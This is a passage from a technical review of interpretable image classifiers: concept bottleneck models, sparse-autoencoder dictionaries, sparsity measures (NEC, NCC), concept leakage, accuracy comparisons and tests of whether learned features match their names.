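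The CLIP embeddings that Yan and colleagues used have $d = 512$ dimensions, so the factor $1-k/d$ is 0.875 with $k = 64$ random directions, 0.5 with 256, 0.25 with 384 and 0 with 512. If the embeddings varied equally in every direction, the head would lose exactly this share of the score's variance.

Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so the head can match the probe mainly in the directions that vary most, which makes the loss smaller. The predicted class also stays the same as long as its score remains the highest. This would explain why 256 random words did so well even though the bound allows half the variance to be lost.

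Random words can preserve all the information in a 512-dimensional embedding if they give 512 linearly independent directions. Yan and colleagues conjecture that random words work because their embeddings are nearly perpendicular, but linear independence is enough, and Bhalla and colleagues cast doubt on the conjecture by measuring an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between random texts in CLIP. The point about linear independence also applies to carefully chosen concepts. Label-free CBM's ImageNet model computes 4,505 concepts from a 2,048-dimensional embedding. If these concepts span the embedding space, a dense head on them could reproduce any linear probe exactly, even if no concept detected what its name describes.

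### A linear probe rewritten as a head on learned features

The theorem is about random layers, but a similar argument applies to sparse autoencoders. In the earlier notation, an embedding is $z = \sum_j a_j d_j + c + e$, with activations $a_j$, decoder vectors $d_j$, a constant vector $c$ and a reconstruction error $e$. Substituting this into a probe's score gives

$$v\cdot z + b = \sum_j (v\cdot d_j)\,a_j + (v\cdot c + b) + v\cdot e.$$

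The first two terms on the right are a linear head on the features. Feature $j$ has weight $v\cdot d_j$, which comes directly from the probe and the dictionary without further training. The head's score differs from the probe's only by $v\cdot e$, which is at most the length of $v$ times the length of the reconstruction error $e$.

The invented zebra photograph has the embedding $(0.5, 0.7, 0.1, 0.5)$, and a zebra probe with the weights $(1, 2, -1, 0.5)$ and no constant gives it a score of 2.05. If the dictionary has only "striped" at $(1,0,0,0)$ and "horse" at $(0,1,0,0)$, with activations of 0.5 and 0.7, the rewritten head gives them the weights 1 and 2 and reaches a score of 1.90. The missing 0.15 comes from the two coordinates that the dictionary leaves out. Losing it would change the classification only if another class's score were about that close to the zebra score.

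In practice the loss is small. De Santis and colleagues passed their pruned autoencoders' reconstructions through the original network's last layer and recovered 96.6% of the original network's accuracy on ImageNet and 98.4% on the bird dataset. That layer is a linear classifier, so the rewritten head would do equally well.

This derivation holds regardless of what the features respond to. Suppose an autoencoder copies each coordinate's positive and negative values into separate features. Those features would be unreadable, but a dense head on them would still match the linear probe exactly. When a dense head on a learned dictionary comes close to a linear probe's accuracy, as DN-CBM's does when its penalty is weak, this shows that the dictionary reconstructs the embedding well, but it is not evidence that the features mean anything.

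### Counting the concepts behind a decision

A head can classify accurately using many random directions, so limiting how many concepts it may use can make accuracy more informative. Srivastava and colleagues proposed measuring the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero head weights per class. They recommend comparing classifiers at NEC 5 because a person can easily check five concepts. They fit heads at the usual series of penalty strengths, pick the one whose NEC is closest to the target, and set its smallest weights to zero until its NEC matches the target exactly.

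The largest weights alone are a poor guide to a denser head's predictions, as with Wong and colleagues' dense classifier. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but five weights per class, Label-free CBM's predictions changed on 49% of the bird photographs and LaBo's on 81%.

NEC counts weights and ignores how much each one contributes to a particular decision. De Santis and colleagues therefore introduced the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For image $i$ and class $r$, let $u_{k,r}^{(i)}$ be the absolute contribution of concept $k$, meaning its value times its weight without the sign. Sort the contributions from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach a share $\tau$ of their sum, usually 95%. NCC is the average of this count over $N$ images and $C$ classes:

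$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i,r}\min\Big\{\kappa:\ \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa}u_{(s),r}^{(i)}\ \ge\ \tau\sum_{k}u_{k,r}^{(i)}\Big\},$$

where $u_{(s),r}^{(i)}$ is the $s$-th largest contribution.

The zebra, horse and tiger classifier from the start of this report has three concepts and no zero weights, so its NEC is 3. The next table shows the NCC calculation for its one photograph.

| Class | Absolute contributions, sorted | 95% of their sum | Sum of the top two | Concepts needed |
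|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1.80, 1.20, 0.10 | 2.945 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Horse | 1.35, 1.20, 0.05 | 2.470 | 2.55 | 2 |
| Tiger | 1.60, 1.35, 0.20 | 2.993 | 2.95 | 3 |

The average is 2.33. With $\tau = 1$, every concept would count and NCC would equal NEC. De Santis and colleagues prove that this equality holds if concept values are never exactly zero. Sparse autoencoder features are often zero, so NCC can be lower than NEC even at $\tau = 1$.

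The difference between the measures matters most for tasks with few classes. A head with $C$ classes and an NEC of 5 has $5C$ non-zero weights, so it can use at most $5C$ concepts, which is 5,000 for ImageNet but only 15 for a task with three classes. Images of a single class can vary widely. ImageNet's pineapples include peeled ones and ones growing in a field, and a classifier may need different concepts for each, though only a few per photograph. On a skin lesion dataset with seven classes, switching from NEC 5 to NCC 5 increased the number of concepts Mechanistic CBM used from 29 to 47 and raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 72.8%. On ImageNet, the same switch raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

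A low NCC is easier to achieve if the dictionary is very sparse. About eight features of De Santis and colleagues' bird autoencoder are active on an average image, so even a completely dense head on the raw activations would have an NCC of about eight at most. The rewritten probe is such a head. A low NCC means that an explanation is short, but random or meaningless inputs can produce short explanations too.

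Srivastava and colleagues measured how well random directions do when the head is sparse. The table compares them with Label-free CBM at NEC 5.

| Dataset and encoder | Random directions | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% |
| 200 birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% |
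| 200 birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% |

On most datasets the named concepts are well ahead of random directions, so the limit works as intended. In the last row, however, random directions beat the concepts by 15 points. The ResNet-18 used there had already been trained to classify the same 200 species, so species differences probably dominate its embedding, and the head can pick the most useful five of 512 random directions for each class. With a CLIP encoder, which had no such training, the random directions are much worse.

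Mechanistic CBM reaches 72.5% on the birds at NEC 5, less than four points above the accuracy with random directions. It appears to use the same encoder, since the two papers report almost identical accuracies for the original network. On ImageNet, also with a ResNet-50, it reaches 71.2%, about 30 points above random directions. So when the encoder has learned the species, high accuracy on the birds is weak evidence for any concept list, but the ImageNet result is hard to explain without useful concepts.

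### Labels that reveal the class

Even a very small NCC offers no protection if the concept labels used in training contain information about the class. This happened with VLG-CBM, which Srivastava and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem. A language model lists visible features for each class, and an object detector searches the training images for them. An image is labelled with a concept if the detector finds it with enough confidence. A new layer on the frozen encoder learns to predict these labels, and a sparse head predicts the class. VLG-CBM reached 75.8% on the birds at NEC 5, compared with 76.7% for the original network.

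To save computation, the detector searches each image only for the concepts listed for that image's class. If "yellow breast" is listed for only one species, all of its positive examples come from that species, and yellow-breasted birds of other species count as negatives. Learning the concept is then almost the same as learning to recognise the species.

De Santis and colleagues tested whether high accuracy shows that the concepts carry the information by replacing every concept with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza", while keeping the number of concepts and their assignment to classes. They included the word "bird" so that the detector would find at least something. VLG-CBM reached nearly the accuracy of the original network at an NCC of about 1.5 with both the real concepts and the random ones. The concepts were serving as class labels, even though an explanation of one or two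 concepts looks ideal.

They then had the detector search every image for every concept. Accuracy fell substantially for both lists and again depended on how many concepts the head could use. The real concepts now did slightly better than the random ones when NCC was low. Mechanistic CBM outperformed its own random-word version more clearly at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similarly accurate from about 10 upwards.

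PS-CBM's labels and the majority-vote labels for the bird photographs also depend on the class, so they may cause the same leak. In both cases a concept usually belongs to several classes, so the leak should be smaller than in VLG-CBM.

Accuracy with random words remained far above chance (0.5% for 200 species), even with class-independent labels and a low NCC, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge. This may be because a labelling model has to base its answer on something when given a concept like "bird pizza". If it consistently picks round or reddish birds, the concept layer learns a real visual property under the wrong name. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can do well without correct names, but not how much of the information comes from soft values and how much from consistent mislabelling.

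### Ways to reduce leakage

Rounding each concept value to 0 or 1 is the simplest remedy, and it removed the leak in Lockhart and colleagues' clusters, but it also removes legitimate uncertainty. In another of their datasets, one class consists of points whose concept is impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept helps identify the class. Rounding reduced accuracy on that dataset from 99.7% to 51.9%. They recovered most of the loss by making many predictions with different neurons switched off at random, rounding each one and averaging the results. Accuracy was then 95.2% on the ambiguous dataset and 49.7% on the original clusters, where the concept should be useless.

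Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but a list of concepts can still carry many bits. Eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough in principle to give each of the 200 bird species its own code. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that binary concepts also leak, though less than unrounded ones.

Another option is to change what the concept layer learns. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that ordinary training requires a value to contain everything about its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. The paper's minimal concept bottleneck adds a penalty for any variation in the value that the concept label doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the value towards 3 on every image that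 has the concept and towards −3 on every image that lacks it, and adds random noise that hides small remaining differences. Formally, the penalty reduces $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that the value $Z_j$ carries about the image $X$ beyond the concept $C_j$.

To measure leakage, they left some known properties out of the concept list. They then checked how much the concept values reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the true concepts already explained. The table shows the results for class-relevant properties at the strongest penalty setting.

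| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (rendered scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| 200 birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals with Attributes | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The Shapes3D result shows that high accuracy does not prove that the concepts carry the information. The task was to recognise an object's shape from concepts that have little to do with shape. The ordinary bottleneck predicted every concept and every class correctly, but almost all of its success on the classes came from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop to 30.1% is therefore not a defect, and on this dataset they are clearly right.

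The remedy is much weaker on photographs. On CIFAR-10 it removed hardly any of the leakage and lowered accuracy by three points. It is also difficult to combine with a frozen encoder, because the training relies on changing the encoder until it produces similar representations for all images with a concept. A single linear layer on fixed embeddings can do little to achieve this.

Instead of preventing leakage, researchers can try to measure it. Makonnen and colleagues estimate

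$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid \hat C, C),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, and compare their errors. If the true concepts left 1.2 bits of uncertainty and adding the predicted values reduced this to 0.5, the leakage would be 0.7 bits. In tests on artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly moved in the right direction. Some came out negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, and the choice of classifier affected them considerably. A low result also wouldn't rule out a side channel that bypasses the concept values.

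Such measurements require the true concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) counts 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020, 72 of which use the bird photographs, whose labels are noisy and incomplete. It offers artificial datasets as an alternative, including one of robots with nine body parts in which every concept label is known by construction. Researchers can use such data to compare architectures, but it doesn't help with a dictionary learned from photographs. A learned feature has no true labels until someone names it, and its leakage depends on the name. If a feature responds only to suspension bridges, its value carries much more extra information under the name "bridge" than under the name "suspension bridge".

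The form of the features may limit leakage. In AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues pass each feature to the head as a single non-negative number and cap very large values. A single number can hold less hidden information than the vector that some other methods assign to each concept. On MPI3D, Almudévar and colleagues found that one such method retained 43.2% of the withheld information, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary bottleneck, though on Shapes3D it retained slightly less than the ordinary bottleneck. Setting negative values to zero also helps. In the cluster example, it would make all points without the concept identical and hide their class.

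Points that have the concept would still differ in how strongly they have it, so some leakage would remain. The autoencoder that copies its input also has only single, non-negative features, yet together they preserve the entire embedding. The number of features therefore matters as much as their form. AnyBottle's 34 features for the ten classes of Imagenette leave far less room for leakage than its 447 features for seven kinds of skin lesion.

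## How accurate are these classifiers when each decision uses few concepts?

An accuracy figure for these classifiers means little unless the reader knows how many concepts each decision uses and which encoder produced the embeddings. In the clearest example, two papers tested DN-CBM on ImageNet with the same CLIP encoder, but one reports 79.5% accuracy and the other 60.2%.

### One method, two accuracies

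The higher figure comes from Rao and colleagues, who compared DN-CBM with a linear probe on three CLIP encoders. The table lists the encoders from weakest to strongest.

| CLIP encoder | ImageNet: probe | ImageNet: DN-CBM | Places365: probe | Places365: DN-CBM | CIFAR-100: probe | CIFAR-100: DN-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 72.9% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.2% | 79.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 83.1% | 82.1% |
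| ViT-L/14 | 83.9% | 83.6% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 87.5% | 86.0% |

DN-CBM is nearly as accurate as the probe on ImageNet and Places365, but nothing forced its head to be sparse. A dense head on a good dictionary should come close to the probe anyway.

De Santis and colleagues limited DN-CBM to an NCC of 5, meaning that five concepts on average make up 95% of the absolute contributions to a class score. ImageNet accuracy fell to 60.2% with ViT-B/16, 20 points below the probe, and to 46.7% with CLIP's ResNet-50, 27 points below the probe. The loss on the 200 bird species was similar. With CLIP's ResNet-50, Gong and colleagues list 68.4% for DN-CBM without this limit, compared with 38.2% at NCC 5.

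This seems to contradict Rao and colleagues, who concluded that DN-CBM can use very few concepts per decision with a small loss of accuracy. However, they used a more lenient count, the number of concepts needed to reach 90% of the class score, in which negative contributions cancel positive ones. Suppose four concepts contribute 3, 2, −2 and −1. The score is 2, and the largest contribution alone exceeds 90% of it. The stricter count uses absolute contributions, which add up to 8, and reaching 95% of that takes all four concepts.

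DN-CBM probably loses so much accuracy under the limit because its features are general. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a great grey shrike, which DN-CBM classified as "scissor-tailed flycatcher" with 9% confidence. The three largest contributions came from "colors" (0.62), "kramer" (0.48) and "field" (0.46). Mechanistic CBM identified the shrike correctly with 70% confidence, mostly because of "black mask across eyes" (4.64). A dictionary learned from general web images has few features that single out a species, so the head has to combine many weakly informative ones, and a limit of about five removes most of them.

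### Five concepts per decision on birds and ImageNet

De Santis and colleagues compared several methods at equal NCC. The "average" columns give the mean accuracy at NCC 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The encoders differ between rows, and the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 not labeled "CLIP" had already been trained to classify the birds and ImageNet, respectively.

| Method | Encoder | Concepts available: birds, ImageNet | Birds, NCC 5 | Birds, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
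|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | | 76.7% | | 76.2% | |
| Mechanistic CBM | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 278, 2,648 | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept checked on every image | ResNet-18 | 535 | 69.1% | 72.3% | | |
| Label-free CBM | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 208, 4,523 | 58.1% | 71.1% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| DN-CBM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 4,096 | 48.1% | 66.2% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
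| DN-CBM | CLIP ResNet-50 | 8,192 | 38.2% | 49.0% | 46.7% | 57.2% |

VLG-CBM has no ImageNet result because running its object detector for every concept on every image would have taken about 300 GPU-days.

Mechanistic CBM is clearly the most accurate at NCC 5, but much of its lead disappears when the classifiers may use more concepts. With NCC 5 removed from the average, mean accuracy on the birds for NCC 10 to 30 is 74.3% for Mechanistic CBM and 73.7% for Label-free CBM, a gap of less than one point compared with nearly 16 at NCC 5. On ImageNet, the means for NCC 10 to 30 are 73.9% for Mechanistic CBM, 71.9% for DN-CBM with ViT-B/16 and 70.5% for Label-free CBM. Accuracy alone therefore gives much less reason to prefer one method when users are willing to read ten or more concepts per decision.

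The encoder accounts for some of the difference between Mechanistic CBM and DN-CBM. Mechanistic CBM uses a ResNet-50 that was trained to separate ImageNet's thousand classes, while DN-CBM uses CLIP, which was trained on captions. In Srivastava and colleagues' test with five weights per class, Label-free CBM was also seven points more accurate on ImageNet with the ordinary ResNet-50 than with CLIP. But the encoder can't explain all of the difference, because Label-free CBM uses the same ResNet-50 as Mechanistic CBM and is ten points less accurate at NCC 5.

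Mechanistic CBM's lead depends on a good labelling model as well as on taking the concepts from the encoder. When an open model replaced GPT-4.1 for labelling and the dictionary stayed the same, Mechanistic CBM's accuracy on ImageNet was 56.8%, below both Label-free CBM and DN-CBM with ViT-B/16.

The open model lowered accuracy on the birds only from 73.7% to 71.4%, although the concept layer learned its concepts much less well. The layer ranked an image with a concept above one without it 74% of the time, down from 90%. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the bird classifier may be more prone to leakage, which is consistent with how well random directions did on the birds with a ResNet-18.

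A classifier that uses few concepts per decision can still use many overall. At NCC 5, Mechanistic CBM gives non-zero weights to 271 of its 278 bird concepts and 2,572 of its 2,648 ImageNet concepts. A person can read one decision quickly, but checking the whole ImageNet model would mean looking at thousands of concepts.

### When named concepts beat unnamed coordinates

Label-free CBM's reported accuracy is much higher in its original paper because Oikarinen and colleagues allowed 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. They also fitted an equally sparse head directly to the encoder's unnamed coordinates, which tests whether concepts are better inputs than those coordinates for a weighted sum with few terms.

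| Dataset | Encoder | Dense head, coordinates | Sparse head, coordinates | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |
| 200 birds | ResNet-18 trained on the birds | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |

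Classifiers that use concepts are three to seven points more accurate than those that use raw coordinates on the first three datasets, and about two points less accurate on the others. The result seems to depend on whether the encoder has already learned the classes. If it has, its final coordinates are good inputs, and replacing them with concepts lowers accuracy slightly. If it hasn't, a sparse head on the raw coordinates loses a lot of accuracy, and using concepts recovers roughly half of the loss.

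This is some of the better evidence that concepts are useful variables as well as readable ones. Having more inputs to choose from can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Label-free CBM chose from only 128 concepts. However, GPT-3 wrote those concepts class by class, so some may help because they point in nearly the same direction as a class name in CLIP's embedding space, rather than because they break the class down into parts.

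### AnyBottle: a small list for the whole classifier

AnyBottle limits the number of features in the entire classifier. Stammer and colleagues used CLIP-DINOiser, a version of CLIP ViT-B/16 adapted to locate things within an image. They report each result as a gap to the teacher, the small non-linear network that guides the selection. The table covers their five datasets of everyday photographs. The last two columns show a version that reduces every feature to "on" or "off", which leaves less room for leakage.

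| Dataset | Features | Gap to teacher (points) | On/off features | Gap to teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 34 | +0.3 | 90 | +0.1 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 89 | +0.3 |
| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 | 141 | −0.9 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 79 | −1.2 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 335 | +0.7 |

On these datasets, a linear probe on the same dictionary uses 16 to 60 times as many active features. The on/off version needs up to about 2.5 times as many features as the graded one but stays within 1.2 points of the teacher. So, at least on these tasks, the classifier doesn't depend heavily on the exact strength of each feature.

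The gaps are small partly because the stopping rule is based on matching the teacher's validation accuracy, so the number of features needed is more informative. Validation accuracy can also overstate how close a classifier is to its teacher. On the dog breeds, AnyBottle matched its teacher on the validation images but was 1.8 points behind on the test images. Stopping earlier, with a tolerance of 0.2 points, saves some features. Imagenette then needed 25 features and ended 0.3 points below the teacher, while the machines needed 89 and ended 0.6 points below.

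Most of the accuracy comes from the features selected first. On Imagenette, the dog breeds dataset, and the mixed animals and machines dataset, 27 or fewer features are enough to reach 90% of the classifier's full accuracy, and a few more are enough to reach 98%. The 98% mark is a better guide to how many features the task needs, because with ten classes a classifier could reach the 90% mark while failing to recognise one class entirely.

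Classifiers for the machines and flowers need more features to reach 90%. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to finer distinctions between the classes, but the way features are selected probably contributes too. For the flowers, the procedure starts by selecting one feature for each species, so a classifier that uses only the first 50 features has no feature chosen specifically for about half the species.

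### PCBM-ReD: close to the probe with hundreds of terms

Of the methods in this section, PCBM-ReD has the highest accuracy and by far the longest explanations. Gong and colleagues report that it averages 86.97% over eleven tasks with CLIP ViT-L/14, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe and 85.72% for LaBo. The tasks range from food and aircraft to textures and satellite images. PCBM-ReD scored 84.5% on ImageNet and 84.8% on the bird task, slightly above the probe on both. It scored below the probe by 1.1 points on aircraft models and 1.7 on satellite images.

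Each of these decisions uses at least 650 phrases, so the results can't be compared with results at NCC 5.

PCBM-ReD and the probe start from different vectors, which may explain how a classifier built on an approximate embedding can beat a probe on the original. Gong and colleagues took the probe's results from the LaBo paper, where the probe used CLIP's embedding before its final projection into the space shared with text. PCBM-ReD uses the embedding after that projection, and its head starts training from the text embeddings of the class names. These differences could easily change the accuracy gap by half a point in either direction.

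Gong and colleagues also compared methods on CLIP's ResNet-50, averaging accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset. PCBM-ReD reached 76.9%, DN-CBM 74.5% and Label-free CBM 71.3%, while the probe reached 77.0%. The methods used different numbers of concepts. Those that can use the embedding more freely mostly ranked higher.

### What it means to match the black box

The "black box" in these comparisons is usually a modest model. De Santis and colleagues use an ordinary ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 with its original final layer. Mechanistic CBM replaces only that layer, so the four-point loss on ImageNet comes from making the last step interpretable. The computation leading up to the concept values remains as opaque as before.

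The reference that Gong and colleagues call an end-to-end model is a linear probe on a frozen encoder. AnyBottle's teacher is a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, also on a frozen encoder. Training the whole network for the task, including the encoder, might have produced a stronger reference in either case. AnyBottle can outperform its teacher. Its features come from small patches and may preserve details that are lost in the teacher's input, a single embedding of the whole image.

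The accuracy lost to short explanations looks larger when the classifiers are compared with a stronger model. Mechanistic CBM scores 72.2% on ImageNet, which is 4 points below its own ResNet-50 and about 12 points below a linear probe on CLIP ViT-L/14. On the bird images it scores 73.7%, 3 points below its ResNet-18 and 11 below the ViT-L/14 probe. ViT-L/14 dates from 2021, so the gap to the best image classifiers of 2026 is probably even larger.

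A better encoder might also help sparse heads more than it helps linear probes. Moving from CLIP's ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 raised the linear probe's ImageNet accuracy by 7 points and DN-CBM's accuracy at NCC 5 by 13.5 points, even though DN-CBM's dictionary was half the size. De Santis and colleagues tested no encoder stronger than ViT-B/16, so their results don't show how much more a stronger one would help.

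## Do the features mean what their names say?

A decision based on five concepts is short enough to read, but it can still mislead. Suppose one of the five is named "bridge". The images that activate this feature may have nothing in common, or they may share something other than a bridge. The dictionary may also have no feature for the bridge's cables, so a reader cannot tell whether the classifier used them. A classifier can be accurate despite these problems, so researchers have to test for them separately.

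### Asking people about the images

Rao and colleagues ran a small user study on DN-CBM's features for CLIP's ResNet-50. They sorted the 8,192 features by how well each feature's decoder vector matched the word chosen as the feature's name, and drew five at random from each of the top 2,000, the middle and the bottom 2,000. For comparison, they drew nine of the embedding's 1,024 raw coordinates in the same way. They named these coordinates with CLIP-Dissect, a tool that compares a unit's activations on many images with CLIP's scores for each word and picks the best fit.

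For each of the 24 units, participants saw 12 images, the four that activated it most in each of three datasets. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it. The 22 participants found the autoencoder's features significantly more consistent than the raw coordinates, and generally better named. Consistency fell as the similarity between decoder vector and name fell, and some features in the bottom group had no recognisable concept, so a low similarity is a useful warning sign. A few features were consistent but had the wrong name, which fits the earlier finding that the vocabulary often lacks the right word.

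The study covered only 15 learned features, and the respondents came from the researchers' institution. They also saw only the images with the strongest activations. A classifier head uses weak activations too, and a feature whose top images all show bridges may respond weakly to cranes and fences.

A second test used photographs of scenes that people had labelled from a list of 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues named the features with these attributes and compared the attributes predicted for each image with the labelled ones. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of attributes on both lists by the number on at least one. DN-CBM scored 18.3%, roughly the score for two lists of ten attributes that share three. Predicting the attributes directly from CLIP's similarity between the image and each attribute scored 22.0%, so the learned dictionary did slightly worse than CLIP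 alone when the attributes were known in advance.

### Matching features to human labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with existing human labels on a much larger scale. The labels were the 312 attributes of the bird photographs and the 80 object categories of COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.

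Their method treats a feature as "on" for an image if its activation is above zero. It then measures how well the feature predicts a label with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts images with both the feature and the label, $FP$ images with only the feature, and $FN$ images with only the label. One-to-one matching gives each label the feature with the highest F1. This underrates a dictionary that has split a concept into several features, so Klotz and colleagues also match labels to small groups of features. In the following invented example, people have labelled photographs 1 to 6 out of ten as "striped".

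| Feature | On for photographs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| striped clothing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.80 |
| busy pattern | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0.71 |
| zebra | 5, 6 | 0.50 |

The best single feature is "striped clothing". Adding the runner-up, "busy pattern", would lower the score to 0.71 because it brings in three photographs without stripes. The group method, fully-binary matching pursuit, instead sets aside photographs 1 to 4 after choosing "striped clothing", then selects the feature that best fits the rest. That feature is "zebra", and the two together match the label perfectly. The search stops when adding another feature no longer improves F1 or the group reaches a set size, usually three. The recommended version chooses each feature with a variant of F1 that penalises false alarms more than misses, because later features can cover the misses.

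Larger dictionaries are more likely to contain features that match a label by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. Groups of features matched the labels better than single features for all four types of autoencoder they tested. The selection method matters a great deal when groups are large. On COCO, with groups of up to ten features from a Matryoshka dictionary of 2,048, matching pursuit scored 0.40 above the untrained baseline, while taking the ten best individual features scored 0.16 above it.

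All the dictionaries scored well below linear probes trained on the labels, so the embeddings contain information about these attributes that no small group of features isolates. Few birds have "purple underparts", which helps explain why none of the top four images for that attribute showed it. For "orange upperparts", three of the top four images showed birds that were orange underneath, so the features had captured the colour but not its location.

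### Changing one thing in the picture

A feature can match a label without responding to the object the label names. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the feature that best matched COCO's "sports ball" label had four top images, all related to tennis, but one showed no visible ball. If someone removed the ball from a picture of a tennis court, this feature would probably stay active.

To test whether features mean what their names say, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs so that, ideally, only one attribute changed. Their bird set has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes; in one edit, for example, a solid breast becomes spotted. The COCO set has 2,534 pairs in which the generator removed one type of object. People checked every COCO pair, but only the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. A later blind check rejected about 11% of a sample of the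 unflagged bird pairs.

The test then looks at the features matched to the added and the removed attribute. It counts an attribute as "on" if at least one of its features is on. $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the share of pairs in which the added attribute switches on, minus the share in which it switches off, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same difference for the removed attribute. The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score is

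$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose 100 edits turn a solid breast into a spotted one. If "spotted" switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, while "solid" switches off in 30 and on in 10, the score is 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. A perfect score would be 2 for the bird edits and 1 for the COCO edits, which add nothing.

Before relying on any metric, Klotz and colleagues checked whether it could tell trained autoencoders from an untrained one and from random activations.

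| Metric | What it measures | Result for the untrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Match score | agreement with human labels | clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | response to a single edit | close to zero |
| Monosemanticity score | similarity of the images that activate a feature | hardly different |
| FMS | how well a predictor can link features to labelled attributes | lower on COCO, hardly different on birds |
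| CKNNA | whether similar embeddings still have similar activations | higher than for trained ones |

The CKNNA result probably arises because an untrained encoder is close to a random projection, which tends to preserve distances between embeddings. The monosemanticity result is more troubling because learned features outscored raw CLIP units on the same measure in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over whole dictionaries, although it was designed for single features, so their result doesn't refute that comparison. It does make a high average poor evidence that training has found concepts.

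### Larger dictionaries match better but respond less

The match scores partly support the expectation that a larger dictionary contains more of the concepts that people label, but the results from edited images often suggest the opposite. The table summarises the results for CLIP embeddings.

| Autoencoder | Birds: size with the best match | Birds: response to edits | COCO: response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
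| BatchTopK | 512 | rises and falls with the match | falls beyond about 1,024 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | rises and falls with the match | rises up to 2,048, but lower overall |
| TopK | 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls beyond about 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

On the bird data, autoencoders with higher match scores also tended to respond better to edits. On COCO, this correlation was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features, because match scores kept improving after the response to edits had started to decline. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes are the best compromise.

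Specialisation could explain the pattern. A large dictionary can include a feature that responds to one spotted species. This feature will match the label "spotted breast" quite well, but painting spots on a different bird won't activate it.

The recommendation of moderate sizes may not apply to dictionaries like DN-CBM's. Klotz and colleagues trained their bird dictionaries on fewer than 11,788 photographs, compared with about three million images for DN-CBM. Two types of autoencoder reconstructed held-out bird embeddings less well as they grew, a sign of overfitting. Too little data can't fully explain why larger dictionaries responded less well to edits, because on COCO the response got worse while reconstruction kept improving. The encoder also matters. With DINOv2 the response declined less, and on the birds the Matryoshka dictionaries responded best at the largest sizes.

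The score doesn't account for activation strength, so a feature that drops from 2.0 to 0.1 after an edit counts as unchanged, even though a classifier head would receive a different input. It also doesn't cover side effects, which Klotz and colleagues measured separately. After an edit, 12% of the COCO categories that should have stayed the same switched on or off, as did 21% of the bird attributes. They consider these numbers low, but one in five is a lot for someone who wants to read individual values. Some of these changes may come from imperfect edits, and others may come from shared features, since "yellow head" and "yellow throat" can both depend on a feature for yellow.

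### Can a language model do the checking?

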